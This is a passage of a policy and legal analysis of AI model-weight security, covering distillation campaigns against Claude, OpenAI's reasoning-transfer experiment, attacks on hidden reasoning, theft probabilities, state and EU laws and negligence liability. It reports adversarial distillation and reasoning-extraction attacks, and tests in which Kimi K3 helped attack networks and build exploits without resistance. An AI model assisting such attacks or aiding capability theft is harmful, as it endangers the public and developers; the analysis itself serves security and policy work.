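Most of the agencies' complaint is commercial. They say distillation lets Chinese companies build frontier models faster and more cheaply, which threatens the American lead. The Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering and multi-step tasks, which The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* calls Claude's most commercially valuable skills. If the copying works, Anthropic loses customers, while people who wanted a cheap programming assistant may gain. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company publishes some of its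 models, has defended distillation as an important part of how open-source AI works.

The safety complaint is that a copy may have a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the NSA and other agencies also warned of stronger Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek. This shows that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, but not that what makes them useful came from an American model.

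Anthropic thinks copies trained on a model's outputs are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it offers no test of this. The claim is plausible for two reasons. If the people making the copy ask the original only for help with ordinary programming, the training data will contain few refusals. Account bans and monitoring are also part of the service that runs the original, so the copy cannot learn them from its outputs.

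There is some evidence that K3 has weak safeguards, whatever its origins. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped attack networks and develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) without any resistance.

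But distillation doesn't force a developer to release a model without safeguards, because the developer can train the distilled model to refuse. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. A company that can do this could also teach a model to decline requests for exploits, so leaving out that safeguard is the company's choice.

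Whether dangerous abilities carry over is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal experiment on cyber skills in which two copies of the same student model were trained on a teacher model's work. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and software tool use that a user can normally see. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning. The tasks were programming and defensive security, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), so the student wasn't simply memorising attacks.

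After the initial training, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on tests of cyber skills. OpenAI then trained both copies further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. After that, the copy trained on the exact reasoning did better only with the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the copy trained on visible material did better.

OpenAI concludes that hiding a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills, but the mixed result supports this only weakly. The experiment also compares two kinds of teaching material, so it measures what the hidden reasoning adds to the visible answers. If the visible answers already transfer most of the dangerous skills, hiding the reasoning won't contain the danger.

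On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, Moonshot's Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and K3 in none. This is a rough check, but it suggests that K3 did not fully acquire the most dangerous skill, even if the agencies are right about its training data. The score doesn't show how much any copying added, because nobody outside Moonshot can test a version of K3 trained without American data.

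The evidence is even thinner for biological weapons. Anthropic's February account lists coding, reasoning, tool use and computer vision among the targets, but not biology. A teacher model that refuses to discuss a pathogen gives the student model nothing on that subject to copy, though the student might still become better at science in general. The safety complaint is therefore reasonably well founded for cyberattacks, where ordinary programming is close to the dangerous skill, but mostly conjecture for pathogens.

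### Making copies worse

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Developers could also limit the depth of reasoning or switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains. But a legitimate customer who came under suspicion would get worse answers and not know why, so a developer that wants to keep its customers will use these measures sparingly.

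Hiding the reasoning hurts customers less. In its own tests, OpenAI cut the average success rate of one kind of attack on hidden reasoning from 54% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For another kind, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These large improvements protect only one of the two kinds of material in OpenAI's experiment. OpenAI still takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

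A developer can prevent distillation more reliably by not selling the model. Anthropic warned in its letter that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had withheld that model from the public, so operators with fraudulent accounts could presumably query only Anthropic's weaker models. Withholding a model means giving up its revenue, which a company protecting a commercial secret would rarely want to do. The public may still prefer that the model be withheld if the danger is grave enough.

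### Why know-how is harder to contain

Someone who learns a developer's algorithmic insights can use them in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret technique that halves the computing power needed is equivalent to about eight months of the field's progress. A rival that steals it saves that time once and then builds on the technique.

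Someone may be able to pick up such a technique from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways insights can leak, in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated several of the ways involving people, such as spies and careless staff, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. An amateur with $1,000 has little chance of copying several terabytes from a data centre, but could hear something useful at a conference.

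The main defence is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and systems hold the complete idea. RAND sets out five security levels for insights that correspond to those for weights. The bottom two are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These restrictions would interfere with research more than equivalent security for weights, because they apply to people's daily work and not just to a file.

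A developer might therefore choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its insights. Whether that makes sense depends on the attacker. A state with large data centres could use leaked insights to train a dangerous model of its own, so strong security for the weights would only delay it. A terrorist group couldn't afford the training, so the insights would be nearly useless to it. The table compares what an attacker would gain from copying the weights and from copying the insights.

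| Route | What the copier gets | What it still needs | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The finished model, with all its abilities | The architecture and enough computing power to run it | States, companies, and criminal or terrorist groups that can obtain the processors |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, probably strongest in the skills it asked about | A capable model to start from, computing power for training, and access to the teacher | Mainly AI developers and states |
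| Stealing insights | Techniques for building this model and later ones | Data, skilled staff and large amounts of computing power for training | Leading developers and states |

Guarding the weights contains the danger best when the people who would do harm can run a model but can't train one. Against a well-equipped state, it mainly delays the danger. The most expensive security levels, SL4 and SL5, are the ones designed to stop states, but a developer that pays for them to protect its weights while leaving its insights exposed may get a shorter delay than it expects.

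### How long others take to catch up

Keeping a model's weights secret does less to contain the danger once anyone can download an equally good model. In 2026 the British institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Perrigo gives a similar range, three to six months, as the usual estimate for open models in general.

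An average lag can hide large differences between skills. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed model succeeded six or seven times. K3 failed on all of the hardest exploits. These gaps may close in a few months if open models keep improving quickly, but the average lag doesn't guarantee it. The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the results are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights.

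The lag also depends on the developers' defences. If distillation is one reason open models follow so closely, stopping it should lengthen the lag. Stolen weights would stay valuable and dangerous for longer, and a state that could no longer copy a model by asking it questions would have more reason to steal its weights. Better protection against distillation should therefore come with better security for the weights.

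A model can lose its commercial value without becoming any less dangerous. Once the owner sells a better model, few customers want the old one. But the new model is closed, with safeguards and monitoring, so it doesn't help a terrorist who can't get past them. A stolen copy of the old model would still be useful to that terrorist, and the danger might grow each year as processors became cheaper and more groups could afford to run it.

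Once an equally capable open model exists, stealing the closed one adds little risk, but everyone now has the same dangerous ability. Only better defences reduce the danger itself, and some take much longer than others. Software repairs may take days or months, but vaccines, protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases can take years. Six months of secrecy might be enough to repair the most important software but barely enough to begin preparing for a new pathogen.

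Progress in algorithms also limits how long secrecy can work, even if nobody leaks or publishes anything. If the computing power needed to match a given model keeps halving every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years. A developer could then match an $80 million training run for about $10 million, even if processors got no cheaper. More companies and states could afford that, and some would probably be less careful than the original developer.

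### Four months or ten years

The longer the weights must stay secret, the more chances thieves have. If the chance of theft is p each year and doesn't change, the chance of at least one theft in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

| Time the weights must stay secret | Chance of theft at 4% a year | At 0.4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| One year | 4% | 0.4% |
| Two years | 7.8% | 0.8% |
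| Ten years | 34% | 3.9% |

An owner that needs to keep its weights secret only until its next model comes out in four months might accept a 4% yearly chance of theft, which is about 1.4% over those four months. If the same weights could help someone build a weapon for the next ten years, the same yearly chance adds up to a one-in-three chance of theft over that period. Keeping the ten-year risk to 1.4% would require cutting the yearly chance to about 0.14%, roughly a thirtieth of what the owner accepted. Protecting a commercial secret and protecting the public can therefore require very different levels of security, even if the attacker and the acceptable total risk are the same.

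The ten-year figure overstates the harm if the danger fades, because a theft in the ninth year would then do less damage than one in the first. Suppose the annual chance of theft is 4% and the harm a theft would cause halves every year as defences improve. The expected harm over ten years is then about 5.6% of what an immediate theft would cause, compared with 34% if the danger never faded. If the harm halves only every five years, which may be more realistic for biology, the figure is about 19%. Faster vaccine development or software repair can therefore reduce the expected harm from a theft as effectively as better security, and it also helps against dangers unrelated to stolen weights.

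The chance of theft won't stay constant. Hackers get better tools, and a storage system that nobody updates becomes easier to break into. But a developer can also improve its security over ten years, and can move weights it no longer uses daily to safer storage.

### Retired models

A developer can keep a model's weights after it stops selling the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. This lets researchers study older models, and the company could make a model available again if customers missed it. It also means keeping the weights secret with no planned end date.

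A retired model is easier to protect than one still being sold because customers no longer need constant access to it. The developer can encrypt the file, store it on equipment with no network connection, and require several people to act together to open it. The developer also has to find and delete every other copy, including those on the servers of cloud companies that ran the model for customers, because forgotten copies could be a greater risk than the archived one.

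The owner has little commercial reason to do any of this well. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, an owner that stood to lose $50 million or less from a theft bought no extra security. A retired model may be worth far less than that.

The neglect probably does little harm in most cases. At the present lag, an ordinary model retired after two years will have had open-weight equivalents for more than a year. The exceptions are models with a dangerous skill that open developers haven't matched, or have deliberately left out by removing hazardous material from their training data. A developer can look for such cases by switching off each archived model's safeguards and comparing it with the best open models. It would have to test for the dangerous skill specifically, since an open model that writes better software may still answer questions about pathogens less accurately.

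If an archived model fails that comparison, deleting the weights would eliminate the risk of theft, but the developer could no longer study the model and would break any promise to preserve it. Offline storage costs little and keeps both options open, as long as someone maintains it. If the developer went bankrupt, though, the weights might pass to a buyer who wanted them for their commercial value and knew nothing about the danger.

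## What must the holder of the weights do by law?

A company that buys a bankrupt developer's weights takes on few legal duties. Trade-secret law requires little of owners, because it exists to protect them. Since 2025, three American states and the European Union have adopted rules to protect the public, but most of these bind the company that trained the model and may not apply to a buyer that only holds a copy.

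### What trade-secret law asks of an owner

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an early version of the state's law on frontier AI, defines the term much as federal law does. The value may be actual or potential, and the owner's efforts must be "reasonable under the circumstances". Closed weights usually meet both conditions.

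An owner that leaves its weights on an open server breaks no duty under trade-secret law, but it may lose that law's protection. If someone copies the weights, the owner may be unable to claim damages or get a court order stopping their use. Federal criminal law uses the same definition of a trade secret, so the owner's carelessness could also help a defendant charged with stealing the weights.

A Texas case shows how courts think about reasonable care. In 1969 DuPont was building a plant to make methanol by a secret process. Two photographers, working for a client they would not name, flew over the site and took pictures before the plant had a roof. A federal appeals court sided with DuPont the following year, holding that the company did not have to cover an unfinished plant, at enormous expense, to prevent improper photography.

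Trade secret law requires the owner to take precautions that are reasonable for the secret's economic value, and potential harm to others doesn't count. A court would probably expect a developer to restrict access to its weights and have staff sign confidentiality agreements, but would be unlikely to expect a shielded building that could withstand an intelligence agency. A dangerous biological model that earns nothing might therefore need only light protection, or might have too little economic value to be a trade secret.

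Trade-secret law also lets the owner give up the secret. Meta could publish Llama 2, and Mistral could respond to its leak by asking for credit, because nobody else had a right to insist on secrecy.

An owner may also keep a theft secret unless another law requires disclosure. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. Since December 2023, federal securities rules have required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. These rules protect customers and shareholders, so a private company that loses only its weights may not have to notify anyone.

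### California's injury test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the three state laws. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

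A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

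California's law sets no minimum level of security, but the developer must comply with its own framework. The state can therefore penalise a company for failing to meet the commitments in its framework, but not for committing to too little, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. The developer may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

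A developer must report unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, only when it "results in death or bodily injury", which makes it a "critical safety incident". The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But the 24-hour deadline also applies only to a critical safety incident, so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't seem to trigger it.

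The law also requires a report when a catastrophic risk materializes. This could cover a theft that leads to more than $1 billion of property damage, even if no one is injured. For cyberattacks and financial crimes, however, the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a gang closely directed a stolen model to take $2 billion from bank accounts, that loss would probably not make the theft of the weights reportable.

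There is a reasonable case for limiting which incidents must be reported, but it doesn't apply to stolen weights. "Unauthorized access" could include an employee opening a file without permission, and a state office that received hundreds of such reports might miss an important one. Confirmed thefts of weights are too rare to cause this problem. A report right after a theft would also be more useful than one after an injury, since the authorities could still look for the thief or warn likely targets.

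SB 53's whistleblower rules use a broader definition, under which a theft counts if it causes injury or property loss. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but not what they may report. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A security engineer could therefore report that the company was ignoring its published rules on weights, even if nobody had stolen any weights.

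### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act. It gave large developers 72 hours to report the theft, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights if the incident provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. The theft of a model known to help with biological weapons would probably have qualified. Developers also had to describe protections against "sophisticated actors", a phrase missing from California's law.

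Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with language almost identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

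The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's injury test. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, but the period now starts when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident involving injury has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so it might be able to ask for earlier notice of thefts. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately dropped such a duty.

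Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, and its governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same injury test and gives developers 72 hours to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

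Illinois mainly adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and must assess the company's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This should make it harder for a company to publish good rules for protecting its weights and then ignore them. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which doesn't specify which attackers the company has to stop.

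The public may not learn of a theft even if it is reported, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries. This secrecy can serve both reasons for protecting weights, since details of a break-in might embarrass the company and help the next thief.

### Small fines and missing holders

California's fines go up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $19 billion a year, so a $1 million fine would equal about 28 minutes of revenue.

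Such a fine would give the owner little reason to spend more on security. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a $1 million fine for every theft would raise the optimal spending of $35 million by only about $22,000. In practice a theft might bring no fine, because the states penalise broken rules and false statements, and a company can lose its weights without breaking a rule or making a false statement. Bad publicity from a lawsuit could matter more than the fine.

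The laws also leave out some holders. All three require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but their main penalty clauses mention only large developers. The laws don't cover a narrow biological model, however dangerous, because it isn't general-purpose. A cloud company that stores someone else's weights has no duties under these laws unless it also trains frontier models, although its contract with the owner may impose some.

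The same gap affects the buyer of a bankrupt developer's weights. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer as someone who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model, and buying a finished one doesn't clearly count. Under New York's first version, if a developer sold all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer took over its duties. Without such a rule, a dangerous model could pass from a company with a published security framework to a buyer with no duty to publish one.

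### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to maintain an adequate level of cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission says the related chapter of its code of practice applies to only a small number of providers.

A company must meet its duties under the AI Act whether or not it signs the voluntary code. If it signs, it can use the code to demonstrate compliance. Otherwise, it must find another way to comply. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

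The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) leaves the exact level of security to the provider, but each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, along with any others the provider expects, given what its models can do. This minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence agencies, so a provider would have to add them itself. The minimum resembles the attackers in RAND's OC3 class, although the code doesn't require SL3.

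The measures are more concrete than anything in the state laws. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that providers must keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. They must prevent unauthorised copying to devices they don't manage and restrict physical access to data centres. A register would also help providers find old copies of retired models.

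A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption applies the idea of marginal risk better than Google's exception, which lets Google compare its protection with that of other closed models. But a provider that judged inferiority by average benchmark scores could stop protecting a model that was unusually capable in virology.

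If a model doesn't qualify for the exemption, a signatory must keep its protections in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The duty therefore continues after the signatory withdraws the model from sale, when it has little commercial reason left to pay for security.

According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days. The code counts the theft of weights as such a breach, so signatories must report it without waiting to see whether it harms anyone.

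artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Under the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $19 billion of revenue, 3% is $570 million. If every theft led to a fine of that size, the owner in the example would raise its spending from $35 million to about $46 million, and its chance of losing the weights would fall from 4.5% to 3.6%. Even this much larger fine leaves it far from the $437 million that would be best for society.

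### Defence contracts and the White House accord

The US government can also impose security requirements as a customer. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Department of Defense to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it buys, which the section defines to include model weights. The framework is meant to build on the department's existing rules, which require contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident affecting certain military information. The weights of an ordinary commercial model might not count as such information.

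Even without a general law on AI, procurement rules can require developers to protect model weights against hostile states. But the rules work only while a developer wants the contract, and the department's main concern is the safety of its own systems. A company that doesn't sell to the military could hold an equally dangerous model without having to follow these rules.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the industry but has no legal force. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to AP, the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could examine how a company protects its weights, but the commitments don't set a security level or a deadline for reporting a theft. The next day, Khanna wrote to five companies to ask about attempts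 to steal weights, but his letters also had no legal force.

| Rule | What the holder must do to secure weights | Breaches it must report | To whom, and how fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret law | Take reasonable care if it wants to keep its protection | None | Nobody | Loss of its own rights |
| California SB 53 | If large, publish and follow its own framework | Access or theft that results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days; a suitable authority, 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
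| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; 24-hour rule as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, from 2028, with an annual audit | As in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours; 24-hour rule as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
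| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provide adequate security; signatories must plan at least for insiders and non-state outsiders | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | AI Office, five days | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US defence procurement | Meet the department's security framework once it applies to the contract | Incidents affecting certain military information | Department of Defense, 72 hours | Possible loss of contracts |
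| White House accord | Maintain internal controls and use an outside auditor | No legal duty | Nobody | None |

### The break-in that OpenAI kept quiet

An intruder read OpenAI's internal staff discussions in early 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until The New York Times reported it in July 2024. According to the newspaper, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI. They saw no need for a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider the break-in a threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

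This was a defensible decision for a company protecting a commercial secret. The secrets belonged to OpenAI, and an announcement might have encouraged other hackers or shown competitors what to look for. OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform, and because no customer data was involved, laws on personal information probably didn't apply.

The public-safety reason raises the question of whether anyone outside OpenAI could have used the information to reduce the danger. The FBI might have known more about the intruder than the company did, or recognised his methods from other break-ins. A confidential report would have let the bureau check OpenAI's belief that he worked alone, without alerting competitors. The case for telling the general public was weaker, since they could have done little with the news.

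None of the three state laws would have required a report even if they had been in force. The intruder didn't reach the weights, and nobody is known to have been hurt. GPT-4 was probably also too small for the laws to cover, since outside estimates put its training well below 10²⁶ operations. The European code might have required a report if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but stolen discussions are a less obvious case than stolen weights.

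Suppose an intruder steals the weights of a current frontier model and the developer discovers it on 1 March. On 1 September someone uses the copy in an attack that injures people, and on 1 October the developer learns that its model was involved. A signatory of the European code would have to report the theft by 6 March. New York's original bill would have required a report by 4 March, provided the theft was evidence of increased risk. Under the laws as enacted, the developer could wait until 4 October in New York and Illinois, and until 16 October in California.

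If the developer never traced the attack to its model, which is quite likely when the thief uses private hardware, it might never have to report the theft to any of the three states. The injury test therefore requires the developer to know what happened to the stolen copy.

### May the owner publish dangerous weights?

No American rule described here forbids an owner from publishing its weights on the grounds that they are dangerous. The state laws treat publication as deployment, which they define to include making a model available for others to copy. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report no later than the release, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could in principle disclose a serious risk and publish the weights the same day.

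If a developer's own framework rules out publishing models above some capability threshold, publishing one anyway would break the law and could cost the developer up to $1 million. But the developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer would therefore still make the final decision, though changing the framework might embarrass it if it had promised caution.

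The first version of New York's law would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the prohibition was removed in a rewrite. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a release. Open-weight developers could reasonably have complained that "unreasonable" was vague, and that they would have had to predict what strangers might do with a model.

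The federal government also tried to control the export of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, so an owner could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing them. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

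The EU comes closest to restricting publication. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories of the EU's code of practice must reduce a model's systemic risks to an acceptable level before going any further with it. This applies to both open and closed models. The provider first judges what is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order could prevent a release if it came in time. Once people had downloaded the weights, it could remove the provider's copy but not theirs.

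Publication also ends most of the duties to protect the weights. Under the state laws, frameworks need to cover only unreleased weights, and the European code lets a signatory stop protecting a model once anyone can download it. The injury test no longer applies either, because using published weights is not unauthorised access. A developer must therefore report in all three states if a thief takes a closed model and one person is hurt as a result, but generally has nothing to report if it publishes the same model and someone who downloaded it hurts one person.

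## Who pays if stolen weights are used to cause harm?

A developer whose weights are stolen may sue the thief for taking a commercial secret. But if someone uses the stolen copy to hurt people, those people or their families may sue the developer for failing to prevent the theft.

### Suing the thief

American trade-secret law lets an owner recover its losses and the thief's profits. A court can also order the thief to stop using the secret and, if the theft was deliberate, award additional damages of up to twice that amount. These remedies are a serious threat to a rival company with offices and customers in the United States, but they are of little use against criminals nobody can identify, and foreign governments are usually immune from such suits. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by an American who said that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because the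 wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States.

Winning such a case wouldn't help anyone else, because the damages cover only the owner's losses. People injured in an attack could sue the attacker, but he may be dead, penniless or abroad, while the developer is easier to find and has money.

### Was the developer careless?

The injured person's most obvious claim against the developer is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim over stolen weights, so predictions are based on similar cases.

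Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for making AI developers pay for harm. He teaches law at Yale and was first author of RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide for developers and policymakers. Theft is one of his reasons. Product liability covers companies that sell or distribute defective products, and a developer has done neither with a copy stolen from storage. Negligence covers stolen weights, including those taken in transit. In May 2025, OpenAI staff with an armed escort carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If a foreign agent had intercepted them because of poor precautions, people harmed with the model could have sued for negligence.

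A developer might reply that it has no duty to protect strangers from criminals. The US government tried this argument after the anthrax letters of 2001 killed Robert Stevens, who worked for a Florida publisher. His widow sued the government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from a laboratory with poor security and that samples had been missing from the Army's laboratory since 1992.

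In *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida rejected the government's argument. It held that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the danger. On the facts Stevens alleged, the laboratories had chosen to work with an extremely dangerous substance, and potential victims had almost no way to protect themselves once it was loose. The court decided only that the laboratories owed a duty. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million without admitting fault, so no trial established whether careless security had caused the death.

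A developer is in a similar position if it knows that its model could help someone make a weapon. Its own tests would be the best evidence that it knew, so it has a reason to test less or keep quiet about the results. Ramakrishnan finds this disturbing because society relies on developers to discover these dangers, and he concludes that liability is no substitute for regulation.

The duty also has gaps. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and it covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If a gang used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the account holders might have no claim against the developer, even if their losses totaled billions.

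### How much care is reasonable?

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand defined carelessness as leaving out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Unlike the reasonable-care standard in trade-secret law, this test includes harm to other people. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a court that applied Hand's test perfectly would expect the developer to spend about $437 million on security, while a purely commercial owner would stop at $35 million.

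Juries would probably compare the developer with its competitors and with whatever standards existed, since they don't make such calculations. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar to whom Weil (2025) responds in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because AI norms are still forming. His objection has some force for chatbots that give bad advice, but less for the security of weights, where detailed standards already exist. A company that skipped the easier of RAND's SL3 controls, or ignored its own published framework, would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

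The developer would have a much better defence if it had met SL3 and an intelligence agency still stole the weights. A jury could hardly blame the developer for failing to reach SL5 if nobody yet knew how to.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The injured person must also show that the developer's carelessness caused at least some of the harm. They must prove that reasonable security would have stopped the theft, and that without the stolen model the attack would not have happened or would have done less harm. They usually have to show that each is more likely than not.

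To prove causation, the injured person has to show that reasonable security would have cut the chance of theft by more than half. Suppose a crime syndicate had a 4.5% chance of stealing the weights, and reasonable security would have cut this to 0.45%. That security would have prevented nine out of ten successful thefts, so the injured person should win on this point. Now suppose an intelligence agency had an 80% chance, which reasonable security would have cut to 60%. This would have prevented only a quarter of its successful thefts, so the injured person should lose. Even a plainly careless developer may therefore escape liability when the thief is a powerful state.

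Showing that the stolen model contributed to the harm can be just as hard. An attacker who runs the weights on private hardware may leave no evidence of which model he used. Even if investigators identify it, the developer can argue that the attacker would have done equally well with an open-weight model. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it becomes more persuasive the longer the stolen copy has been in circulation.

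Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescribed overdose, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to reason similarly in AI cases, giving injured people more leeway on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In cases about stolen weights, this would most help people suing a developer that had left an obvious hole in its security.

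### Does the thief's crime end the developer's liability?

A developer's remaining defence is that the criminals caused the harm. It would argue that their crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability. However, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a crime doesn't have this effect if the defendant was careless in failing to guard against it. Since the purpose of guarding weights is to prevent theft, a developer could not easily argue that the theft released it from liability.

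An attack with stolen weights involves at least two crimes, often by different people. If a syndicate publishes the weights after a failed ransom demand and a stranger uses them in an attack four years later, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen that sequence. That argument would be weaker if the developer's own safety policy gave misuse by strangers as a reason to guard the weights. Courts may get more guidance from the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project the institute approved in October 2024 to set out principles based on existing tort law.

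### The Anchorage explosion

Under strict liability, a holder may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting.

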